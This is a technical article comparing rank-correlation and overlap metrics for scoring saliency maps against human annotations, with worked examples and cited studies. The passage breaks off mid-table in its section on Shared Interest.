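# Scoring saliency explanations against human annotations: rank correlation and overlap metrics

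## How a heat map is compared with human marks

A saliency map, or heat map, is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much each part mattered to a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels. For a model that reads text or program code, they are words or code tokens, the short pieces into which the model splits its input. The scores can be overlaid on a photograph as colours from blue to red, with red marking the areas that supposedly mattered most. Doctors, software developers and regulators want such maps because a neural network computes its answer from millions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why a scan was classified as "malignant".

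An explainer is a method that produces saliency maps. Two explainers applied to the same model and input can give quite different maps, so researchers need a way to tell which is better. One popular way is to have annotators mark the parts of each input they consider important. A formula then scores how well each map matches the marks, and the explainer with the highest average score over many inputs ranks first. This procedure is cheap and easy to understand, but changing the formula can change which explainer ranks first, even when the maps and marks stay the same.

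### Three explainers and the look of their maps

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) defines saliency as the output of any function that scores how important each input feature is to the model's output. This definition allows any method of computing the scores, and three widely used explainers compute them so differently that an experienced viewer can tell their maps apart.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for explaining convolutional networks, which pass a picture through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers holds a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class (say, "dog") changes with each grid, adds the grids together using those measurements as weights, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting grid has 14 by 14 cells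 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, a common later network, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). Software then stretches the grid to the size of the picture and smooths the steps between cells. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so a Grad-CAM map is a smooth blob whatever the shape of the evidence.

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), gives each pixel its own score. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image and measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel along the way. A pixel's score is its average sensitivity multiplied by the change in its value from the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two images. Neighbouring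 pixels can get very different scores, which produces a map of scattered points. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) traces part of this scatter to stretches of the path where the gradients are large on irrelevant pixels.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random selections of them, and record how the model's output changes. They then fit a linear model to the results and use each patch's weight as its score. For text, the units are words. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used up to 150 patches per image and 1,200 altered copies. Every pixel in a patch receives the same score, so a LIME map consists of flat patches with hard edges.

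### What people mark

The human data vary at least as much. Researchers use the term "human ground truth" for the features that people marked, ranked or looked at. The term is slightly too strong, because what people produce depends heavily on the task they are given.

Existing annotations are the easiest standard to obtain, since image collections often come with boxes or outlines around objects. Boggust and colleagues reuse boxes around dogs and vehicles from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and traced outlines of skin lesions. An outline gives a mask, a map that marks each feature as either in or out. The mask records where the object is, but the people who drew a box around a dog had no particular reason to think about which part identifies it as a dog.

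For text, annotators mark the words or sentences that support a conclusion. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven such datasets, including film reviews and factual claims with the supporting passages marked. DeYoung and colleagues warn that these marks are usually enough to support the conclusion but don't cover all the evidence. An annotator who finds one strongly negative phrase in a review may stop there, and an explainer that highlights a second, equally negative phrase then gets no credit for it. They therefore collected exhaustive marks for at least part of the test data in some of the datasets.

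Annotators also disagree with one another, so researchers combine marks from several people. Taking a majority vote on each word again produces a mask. DeYoung and colleagues did this for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, with three annotators per document. Individual annotators matched the majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This figure overstates their agreement because each annotator's own marks counted toward the majority. Averaging the marks instead preserves differences in degree, which a majority vote discards. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents an explainer for models that answer questions about images, uses only questions with maps from at least three people and averages the maps for each question.

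In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected graded marks through an online game, ClickMe. A player sees a photograph labelled with its category and paints over the parts that are most informative for recognising it. A neural network classifies a version that shows only the painted areas, slightly enlarged. The player has seven seconds and earns more points the sooner the network identifies the object correctly. The game produced 472,946 maps from 1,235 participants, covering 196,499 images. The pooled value of a spot reflects how often participants painted it. In a separate test, people shown only the top 40 percent of the marked features, which came to 6 percent of all pixels, detected animals in briefly flashed images as well as they did with the whole picture.

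ClickMe players favored the faces of animals, even snakes, and the fronts of vehicles. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) contrasts this with object outlines, which cover the tail as fully as the head. An explainer that highlights a whole dog will therefore tend to score better against an outline than against a click map, and one that highlights only the face will tend to do the reverse.

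Small changes to the task also affect how useful people's marks are. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred picture with a question about it and asked them to sharpen the important regions by rubbing them. They tested three versions of this task by having a second group answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. The second group was right 78.7 percent of the time when the first group had seen the blurred picture and the correct answer, but only 71.2 percent when the first group had also seen the original, sharp picture.

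Eye-tracking provides a human standard without asking people to mark anything. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses maps of where viewers' eyes rested on an image as ground truth. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used ordinary webcams to record readers as they searched a paragraph for an answer, and scored each word by its share of the total reading time. They then compared these scores with the answer words that annotators had marked. The probability that a marked word had been looked at longer than an unmarked one was about 60 percent in English and Spanish and 70 percent in German, compared with 50 percent by chance. Despite this loose match, the two standards ranked the explanation methods in a similar order. For mammograms, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration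 suggest eye-tracking as an indirect standard in *Evaluating Explainability*, because radiologists often also consider the tissue around a lesion, which outlines leave out.

### The formulas

Some of these standards are graded and some are masks, and the formulas divide along roughly the same line.

Spearman correlation compares two orderings. Rank the features by the map's scores, rank them again by the human standard, and let *d* be the difference between a feature's two ranks. With *n* features and no ties,

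ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change it. Features with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Ties are common because all pixels in a LIME patch have the same score, as do all pixels outside a mask.

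Overlap metrics need two masks. A graded map becomes a mask through discretisation, which means keeping every feature above some threshold or keeping the *k* features with the highest scores. Let S be the set of features in the explainer's mask and H the set in the human mask. The intersection, |S ∩ H|, is the number of features in both, and the other metrics put that number in proportion:

- IoU (intersection over union, also the Jaccard index) = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|, where the union S ∪ H holds every feature that lies in at least one of the masks
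- Dice = 2|S ∩ H| / (|S| + |H|)
- Precision = |S ∩ H| / |S|, the share of highlighted features that people marked
- Recall = |S ∩ H| / |H|, the share of marked features that the explainer highlighted
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and people mark 20 of them, a prevalence of 0.2. One map highlights 10 pixels, all inside the marked region, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another highlights 40 pixels, including all 20 that people marked, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The first map highlights too few pixels and the second too many. Precision and recall show this difference, but both maps have the same IoU (0.5) and Dice score (0.67).

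Substituting the definitions of precision and recall into F1 gives exactly Dice. Dice also equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice and IoU always rank the maps for a single input in the same order. Their averages over several images can rank explainers differently. If one explainer scores an IoU of 0 on one image and 1 on the next, while another scores 0.45 on both, the first has the higher mean IoU (0.50 to 0.45) but the lower mean Dice (0.50 to 0.62).

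For graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues also use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve obtained by varying the threshold across all the scores.

Studies often report a ranking metric and an overlap metric side by side. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears, uses both to compare explainers with one another. Grad-CAM and LIME reach an IoU of 0.63 and a Spearman correlation of 0.57. LIME and SHAP, an explainer that uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among features, reach 0.54 and 0.48, so the first pair is closer by both metrics. The study also scores Grad-CAM against the parasites that annotators marked, and finds an IoU of 0.79 for one species. It cautions against comparing that figure with the 0.85 from earlier work on a different kind of smear, because the datasets, the annotations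 and the rules for turning maps into masks all differ, and the same caution applies to most published IoU values.

### Matching people and matching the model

All of these formulas measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people consider important. Plausibility is different from faithfulness, or fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with human marks does not establish that the model relied on the marked words.

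A map's agreement with human marks and its faithfulness to the model diverge whenever the model and people rely on different evidence. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this information will score badly against a tumour outline, even though it correctly shows what the classifier uses. Conversely, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that a map can align closely with the target and still misrepresent a model that relies on the surroundings. Annotators can mark where a tumour is, but they have no access to the evidence a network uses internally. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) reports cases of this kind, in which a map agreed closely with the region people had outlined, but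 the selected pixels alone did not keep the network confident.

A low plausibility score is therefore ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. Those pixels count as errors when scored against a box around the butterfly, but they may equally be correct, because the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that distinguished errors in the explanation method from errors in the model, so they derived their method from axioms.

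Researchers can also test faithfulness directly. DeYoung and colleagues delete the highlighted words and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer drops; a large drop suggests that the words mattered. But a text with missing words, or a photograph with grey patches, may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and confidence may fall for that reason alone. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use such deletion tests and call them imperfect. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness may be even wider for language models. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Transparent AI* that the size and design of these models make it easier for an explanation to convince a reader without reflecting the computation behind the output.

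Plausibility still matters, because a radiologist who cannot connect a heat map with anything in the anatomy will get little use from it. But the order of the tests matters too. Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before fidelity, arguing that an explanation that disagrees with expert annotations may offer little insight, even if it closely follows the model's workings. For their own flawed classifier, this would mean rejecting the map that exposes the flaw.

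### Ten words, two explainers

The choice of formula can decide which explainer scores higher, even when faithfulness is set aside and the human ranking is not in doubt. Suppose people rank the ten words of a text from 1, the most important, to 10. Explainer A swaps the top three words with the next three and ranks the rest correctly. Explainer B ranks the top three correctly and reverses the other seven. A has the higher rank correlation with the human ranking, but B has the higher top-three overlap.

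| Rank by people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A scores well above B on Spearman correlation. A has six words out of place by three ranks each, so Σd² = 6 × 9 = 54 and ρ = 1 − 324/990 = 0.67. B also has six words out of place, but by 6, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 6 ranks, so Σd² = 112 and ρ = 1 − 672/990 = 0.32.

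Now keep only the top three words on each side. People's mask holds words 1, 2 and 3. A's holds words 4, 5 and 6, which makes its IoU 0, and B's is identical to people's, which makes its IoU 1. B wins as decisively as anyone can. With the top six, A's mask holds words 1 to 6 and matches people's exactly, for an IoU of 1. B's holds words 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. It shares three words with people's mask out of nine in the union, for an IoU of 0.33. The full run of cut-offs shows where the lead changes hands:

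| Words kept (k) | IoU of A | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.80 |

B leads up to *k* = 4 and A from *k* = 5 onwards. Dice would give the same winner in every row.

Spearman correlation penalizes an error of three ranks equally at the top and bottom of the list, so B is penalized heavily for scrambling words that people thought hardly mattered. Top-*k* IoU counts only errors that move a word across the cutoff between ranks *k* and *k* + 1. All of A's errors cross the cutoff at *k* = 3, and none crosses the cutoff at *k* = 6. B is therefore better for someone who will glance at three highlighted words, while A is better for someone who wants the whole upper half of the evidence.

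The table also depends on the human mask growing along with the explainer's. This is often impossible because annotators marked a fixed set of words without ranking them. If people had marked only words 1, 2 and 3, and each explainer highlighted six words, A and B would tie, each with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an IoU of 0.5.

Researchers have responded to this instability in four ways. Das and colleagues compare rankings, which stay the same however peaked or diffuse the map is. Boggust and colleagues compare regions, measuring how much the features an explainer picks out overlap with those that people marked. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) computes IoU at nineteen thresholds and takes the area under the resulting curve, which avoids choosing a single cut-off. Others object to scoring the same map under every metric, and propose first converting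 each explainer's output into the map best suited to the metric being used.

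## The case for comparing rankings

Saliency scores and human annotations rarely come in the same units. One explainer's scores may run from 0 to 0.01 and another's from −3 to 40, while human annotations may be measured in brush strokes or seconds of looking. Comparing rankings avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the features. It also needs no cutoff for what counts as "important", and it preserves the difference between features people found fairly important and those they found slightly important.

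Das and colleagues chose ranks because of a setting called temperature. The networks they studied have attention weights, numbers that add up to 1 and set how much each region of a picture contributes to the next step of the computation. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on the top regions and raising it spreads the weight out, but the order of the regions stays the same. For example, if four regions have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, cutting the temperature to a tenth changes the weights to roughly 0.946, 0.053, 0.001 and 0. Because the order is unchanged, the Spearman correlation between the two sets is 1, but the Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is only 0.80. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, give a related reason for using ranks on sparse heat maps, where the scores are far from normally distributed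 and a pixel's rank matters more than its exact value.

Cutting a graded human map into a mask discards the differences between pixels on the same side of the cutoff. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, criticize the standard tools for judging a diagnostic marker for a similar reason: they force researchers to turn a graded outcome into a yes-or-no one. In their example, a Mayo Clinic trial on a liver disease with survival past four years as the outcome, a patient who died a week short of four years counts the same as one who died in the first month.

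### Blurred pictures and blurred code

The best-known early results come from the sharpening task of Das and colleagues. In the version that worked best, people sharpened as little of the picture as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. About 800 online workers produced maps for 58,475 picture-question pairs in the training data and 1,374 in the validation data. Das and colleagues shrank every human and machine map to a 14-by-14 grid and correlated the ranks of the 196 cells.

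| Compared with a human map | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.00 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (three maps) | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Predicted eye fixations, without the question | 0.50 |
| Another person's map | 0.62 |

The two networks were among the leading visual question answering systems at the time. Both did much worse than a general model of where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds, even though that model never receives the question. Much of its score comes from a shared preference for the centre of the picture. Das and colleagues concluded that the networks did not seem to attend to the same regions as people.

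A network can also score higher than another person does, so agreement between people is a useful reference point but not an upper limit. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a network that learned directly from these human maps and beat the human figure by 0.045, reaching about 0.67. A comparison between two people includes the quirks of both, while a network that has learned from thousands of maps averages most quirks out. If each person's map were a common pattern plus independent noise, and the correlation between people were 0.62, the common pattern would correlate with each person's map at about √0.62, or 0.79.

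In *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023) applied the same idea to programmers. They recorded 98 sessions in which 27 developers tried to fix 16 small Java programs. The editor blurred all the code except the token at the cursor and three tokens on either side. Each token's score was the share of the session during which it was visible. The scores of two developers working on the same program had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.56. The attention weights of two repair models, Recoder and SequenceR, had correlations of 0.44 and 0.35 with the developers' scores.

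Huber and colleagues calculated these means after discarding every pair of maps whose correlation had a p-value above 0.05. For a program of 50 tokens, this rule removes correlations between about −0.28 and 0.28. It may have removed more of these weakly correlated pairs from one comparison than from another, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.44 is less certain than it looks.

The same study shows that rank correlation leaves out how much attention each line gets. Developers gave 36.8 percent of their attention to the faulty line, while SequenceR gave it 67.1 percent and Recoder 12.7 percent. The models' correlations of 0.35 and 0.44 don't show that SequenceR gave the line more attention than developers did and Recoder gave it less. Fewer than 3 percent of the models' proposed fixes were correct, compared with 67.3 percent of the developers' fixes.

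Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, used an eye-tracker instead, since blurring may change how people read. Twenty-five developers and three language models answered the same questions about code. The Spearman correlation with the developers was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, both trained on code, and 0.04 for GPT-J, trained mainly on ordinary text. This is at least the order a sensible measure should produce.

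Ranks are hardest to replace when the human and model signals measure quite different things. In *CogAdapt*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of 37 people reading 32 Java programs with the internal activity of two code models, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.7-Flash. The human signals were gaze and the strength of theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. The model signals included how far the internal representation moves from one token to the next. These model signals measure computation and are not quite saliency maps, but they pose the same scoring problem, because no level of theta power corresponds to a particular movement inside a network. Zhang and colleagues chose Spearman correlation because the units differed. Within short regions of code, the median correlations ran from 0.18 to 0.24. They still had to make some decisions about scale, since they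 standardised and averaged five model signals before ranking the result.

### How much the bottom of the list counts

All these studies weight the least and most important features equally. Suppose people have ranked 100 cells of a picture, and four explainers make different mistakes.

| What the explainer does | Spearman correlation | Top-ten cells found |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the top ten correctly and shuffles the other 90 | 0.27 on average | 10 |
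| Swaps the top ten with the next ten | 0.99 | 0 |
| Puts the top ten last and keeps the other 90 in order | 0.46 | 0 |
| Shuffles the top ten and orders the other 90 correctly | 0.999 on average | 10 |

Shuffling *m* features gives an average Σd² of m(m² − 1)/6. For 90 cells this is 121,485, so the first explainer scores 1 − 728,910/999,900 = 0.27. The second moves 20 cells by ten ranks each, so Σd² is only 2,000 and the score is 0.99. The third places the ten most important cells below all the others and still scores higher than the first, because the other 90 cells move by only ten ranks each.

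Adding more cells would not help. On a large map, an explainer that orders the top fraction *f* of the cells correctly and the rest at random scores about 1 − (1 − *f*)³, regardless of the number of cells. The score is about 0.27 if the top tenth is in the correct order and 0.88 if the top half is.

A theorem shows how the weight is distributed, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of marked cells that an explainer highlights against the share of unmarked cells that it highlights, as the threshold moves through all the scores. Gneiting and Walz explain that the AUC is also the probability that a randomly drawn marked cell has a higher score than a randomly drawn unmarked cell, with a tie counting as half. A random map gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

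Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, prove that for two graded maps without ties,

(ρ + 1)/2 = 6 ∫ α(1 − α) AUC(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Here AUC(α) is the score an explainer would get if people's mask contained every cell above the fraction α of their ranking. At α = 0.9, the mask holds the top tenth. Spearman correlation therefore averages over every possible cut-off on the human side, with weight 6α(1 − α). The weight is largest at α = 0.5, where the mask separates the higher-ranked half of the cells from the lower-ranked half, a distinction few people who look at a heat map care about. Cut-offs that isolate the top tenth or less carry only 2.8 percent of the total weight.

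In practice, the harm probably resembles the first row of the table more than the second. An explainer is unlikely to order 80 unimportant cells exactly as people do, because people have no firm order for them. Hardly anyone has a view on whether a patch of sky matters more than a patch of lawn. Comparing these cells mostly adds noise, which pulls the correlations of both good and bad explainers towards zero. A correlation of 0.25 can therefore come from a map that highlights the right place or from one that is vaguely right everywhere.

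### When people only say yes or no

Many human annotations are binary masks, so all the marked cells tie with each other, as do all the unmarked cells. When tied cells are given their average rank, the scale of the Spearman correlation depends on the size of the marked region.

Take a large map of *n* cells with no ties in the explainer's scores, and let people mark a fraction *p* of the cells. Number the ranks so that *n* is the highest score. The human side has only two different ranks, so ρ is the Pearson correlation between the explainer's ranks and a variable that is 1 for marked cells and 0 for the others. Three facts give the result:

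- The mean rank of the marked cells exceeds that of the unmarked cells by n(AUC − ½).
- The covariance is p(1 − p) times this difference.
- The standard deviations are about n/√12 for the ranks and √(p(1 − p)) for the mask.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ = (2·AUC − 1) · √(3p(1 − p))

For a single picture, *p* is fixed, so Spearman correlation ranks explainers that produce no tied scores in the same order as the AUC does. The second factor is also the highest correlation these explainers can reach, and it falls as the object gets smaller. Some researchers break ties in the annotation at random instead of averaging the ranks, which lowers the limit to 3p(1 − p) on average.

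| Share of cells marked (p) | Highest ρ, average ranks | Highest ρ, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Averaging Spearman correlation over pictures therefore favours explainers that do well on large objects. For example, an object might fill 40 percent of the cells in one picture and 5 percent in another. Explainer A has an AUC of 0.95 on the large object and 0.75 on the small one, while explainer B has 0.80 and 1.00. B has the higher mean AUC (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher mean Spearman correlation (0.48 to 0.44). This weighting is hard to defend for medical scans, where the lesions people miss are often small.

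Ties in the explainer's own map can also give a less accurate map the higher score. Suppose people mark 20 of 100 cells. A graded map that scores every marked cell above every unmarked one, with no ties, has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human mask. Now take a map with only two levels, as LIME might produce from a few large patches, that highlights 20 cells, 16 of them correctly. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, gives the formula for two yes-or-no variables, which here comes to (100 × 76 − 80 × 80)/1,600 = 0.75, so the two-level map scores higher despite its four false cells. By AUC, the graded map scores higher, 1 to 0.875. Researchers adopted ranks to preserve gradation, but when the human annotation is a mask, gradation lowers the score of a flawless map.

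Das and colleagues had many ties in their human maps because people left large parts of each picture untouched. They broke the ties by adding tiny random noise to the maps and averaged the results over three trials. If two people sharpened the same 30 percent of the grid in the same order and left the rest alone, separate noise in each map would reduce their correlation to about 0.66. The published agreement of 0.62 may therefore understate how well people agree, by an amount that depends on how large the untouched areas were.

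Sparse maps also limit how negative the correlation can be. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) points out that with discrete values the attainable range is generally narrower than −1 to 1 and depends on how the values are distributed, so the number alone can mislead. When two maps each leave 90 percent of the pixels at zero and highlight entirely different places, their correlation is only −0.11, the lowest value possible for maps that sparse.

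Dawoud and colleagues revealed 102 pictures piece by piece, starting with the most relevant pixels according to either an explanation method or human maps from the ClickMe game, and asked people to name the object. The explanation methods were layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network; occlusion, which covers patches and records the drop in confidence; and ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples. At the last step of the reveal, the relevance propagation maps correlated weakly with the ClickMe maps, while the occlusion and ProtoPNet maps often had correlations near or slightly below zero. Dawoud and colleagues note that maps highlighting completely different image regions could produce such values, and on sparse maps a slightly negative score may indeed mean total disagreement.

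People nevertheless recognised the object in 84 percent of rounds with relevance propagation, 75 percent with occlusion and 88 percent with ProtoPNet, compared with 81 percent for the human maps. ProtoPNet had the advantage of revealing more pixels. Even so, a map can evidently help people without resembling the order in which they would have marked the picture.

Walz and colleagues' coefficient of monotone association corrects for ties in the human ranking by treating the human standard as an outcome to predict. It divides the covariance of the two sets of average ranks by the variance of the human ranks, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. With a mask, the coefficient equals the AUC, and with two graded maps without ties it equals (ρ + 1)/2. Any map that orders the cells without contradicting the human standard scores 1, however small the object, as does the flawless map in the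 example above. The coefficient still gives heavy weight to the middle of a graded ranking.

### Tiny differences and Pearson correlation

Ranks can also change when the scores hardly do. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two explainers give "great" scores of 1.00 and 0.80. Both give the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. The two heat maps would look the same to a reader. Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is −0.43 and Spearman correlation is −0.25, while Pearson correlation is 0.99.

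Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation for this reason. They compared explainers with one another on four text datasets, without human marks, and found consistently higher agreement with Pearson correlation than with Kendall's τ. They take the higher figures as the better estimate of agreement. However, part of the gap arises because the two coefficients have different scales. In one comparison, Integrated Gradients and an explainer called DeepLIFT had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a τ of 0.43, but normally distributed scores with the same Pearson correlation would have a τ of 0.44. A comparison on film reviews supports the recommendation better, because Pearson correlation was 0.94 and τ was 0.68, below the 0.78 expected for normal data. Small differences among unimportant words may well account for that shortfall.

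Pearson correlation has the problem that led Das and colleagues to use ranks, since changing the temperature alone lowered it to 0.80 in the four-region example. It can also depend on a single feature. In the film sentence, the score for "great" almost entirely determines the correlation, so rearranging the scores of the other six words would barely change it. That is reasonable when one word is decisive, but less so when people marked a dozen words and the explainer scores one of them far above the rest. Pearson correlation suits cases where the human and explainer values have a comparable meaning, such as shares of attention. Ranks are safer when the shape of the distribution is just a by-product of the method.

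### Repairs that keep the ranks

Weighting the top of the rankings more heavily reduces the influence of the bottom while still using ranks. Rank-biased overlap, a measure from research on search engines, calculates the share of features that the two lists have in common down to each depth. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, the explainer that orders the top ten of 100 cells correctly and shuffles the rest scores about 0.88, and the one that swaps the top ten with the next ten scores 0.25. This reverses the Spearman result. With a factor of 0.99, the swapping explainer leads again, 0.87 to 0.81. The factor acts as a soft cut-off that the evaluator has to choose.

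Averaging over a coarser grid reduces the effect of small differences between neighbouring pixels on the ranking. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid averages 256 pixels, which largely evens out the scatter of a method like Integrated Gradients. Paltenghi and colleagues pooled tokens into whole lines when they predicted where a developer would look next, partly because language models attend to punctuation and line breaks that people ignore. At the line level, the best model-based prediction agreed with developers less than they agreed with one another when measured by Spearman correlation, but more when measured by top-three overlap. Pooling does not reduce the influence of low-ranked cells on Spearman correlation, so swapping the top tenth of the cells with the next tenth still scores 0.99 on any large grid. Pooling can also hide a small lesion by averaging it with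 the healthy tissue in its cell.

Researchers can also rank only the features that people marked, which removes the unmarked background and its ties. This requires graded marks, because the features inside a plain mask are all tied. With ten marked cells, the correlation for a random order has a standard deviation of 0.33 around zero, so the score means little until it is averaged over many pictures. The score also ignores everything outside the marks. An explainer that ranked the ten marked cells below all the others, but in the right order among themselves, would score a perfect 1. Reporting the AUC between marked and unmarked cells as well would reveal this error, because the AUC would be 0.

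## The case for marking regions and measuring their overlap

A radiologist looking at a heat map of a scan mainly wants to know whether the red patch lies on the tumour. For this, the ranking of pixels within the patch hardly matters, and their ranking within the blue background doesn't matter at all. Spearman correlation depends heavily on these rankings. Overlap metrics ignore them and treat the heat map as a region that stands out from its surroundings, which is probably how most people see it.

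Annotators usually produce regions as well. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image datasets for testing explainers, on subjects ranging from lung nodules to X-rayed luggage. Seven have pixel-level masks and one has boxes. An overlap metric can use such annotations directly, whereas a ranking metric must handle thousands of tied pixels. Unlike a correlation coefficient, precision and recall also show what kind of mistake a map makes.

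### Highlighting too little and too much

Suppose people mark an object of 20 pixels in a picture of 100, and four maps highlight regions of different sizes.

| Highlighted pixels | Intersection | Precision | Recall | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all inside the object | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 20, exactly the object | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50, including the object | 20 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
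| 100, the whole picture | 20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The five-pixel map misses three quarters of the object but highlights no background. The fifty-pixel map covers the whole object along with 30 pixels of background. The larger map scores higher on IoU and Dice, while the smaller one scores higher on precision. An evaluator who sees all the columns can decide which error matters more for the task.

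The intersection on its own is a poor score because highlighting another pixel can raise it but never lower it. Highlighting the whole picture gives the same score of 20 as highlighting exactly the object. The other metrics divide by a quantity that grows with the explainer's mask, so highlighting background pixels lowers the score.

*From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (Bertolini, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses a weak version of the intersection to evaluate explanations of a network that detects dead tissue in microscope slides of rat liver. The researchers cut each slide into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and checked whether the explainer's mask shared at least one pixel with the pathologists' annotations. It did in more than 90 percent of cases, even when the mask held only the top 5 percent of pixels. They take this as strong evidence that the maps do not succeed just by highlighting "enough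 pixels". But 5 percent of a tile is about 13,000 pixels, and the mask passes this test even if only one of them lies inside the annotation.

Their precision figures are more informative. At every cut-off they tried, an average of 40 to 50 percent of the highlighted area lay inside the annotations. Bertolini and colleagues suggest that the network detects the border between healthy and dead tissue, which would put about half of the highlighted pixels on each side. They may be right, but a map unrelated to the annotations would also have the same precision at every cut-off, equal to the average share of a tile that the pathologists marked. These maps did not become more precise as the cut-off tightened, as they would have if they had ranked dead tissue above healthy tissue.

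IoU penalises a map for being larger or smaller than the object. The score cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so a map a quarter or four times the size of the object scores at most 0.25.

Adding a marked pixel to a saliency map increases the intersection by one and leaves the union unchanged, while adding an unmarked pixel increases only the union by one. If an explainer adds *a* marked and *b* unmarked pixels, the new IoU is (|S ∩ H| + a) / (|S ∪ H| + b), which exceeds the old one when a/b is greater than the old IoU. Equivalently, IoU rises when the share of marked pixels among those added exceeds half the current Dice score. The five-pixel map has a Dice score of 0.40, so adding pixels raises its score if more than one in five of them is marked. Both metrics therefore reward a map for extending well past the edges of an object, unless it already fits well.

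### Shared Interest

Boggust and colleagues give the fullest account of what can be learned from overlap. Their system, Shared Interest, computes three scores for each input: IoU Coverage, Ground Truth Coverage (recall) and Saliency Coverage (precision). They combine these scores with whether the model answered correctly to define eight patterns, shown here with their examples from an image classifier.

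| Scores | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: nearly all of a trailer truck | Confuser: a picture labelled "moped" that the model calls a motor scooter |
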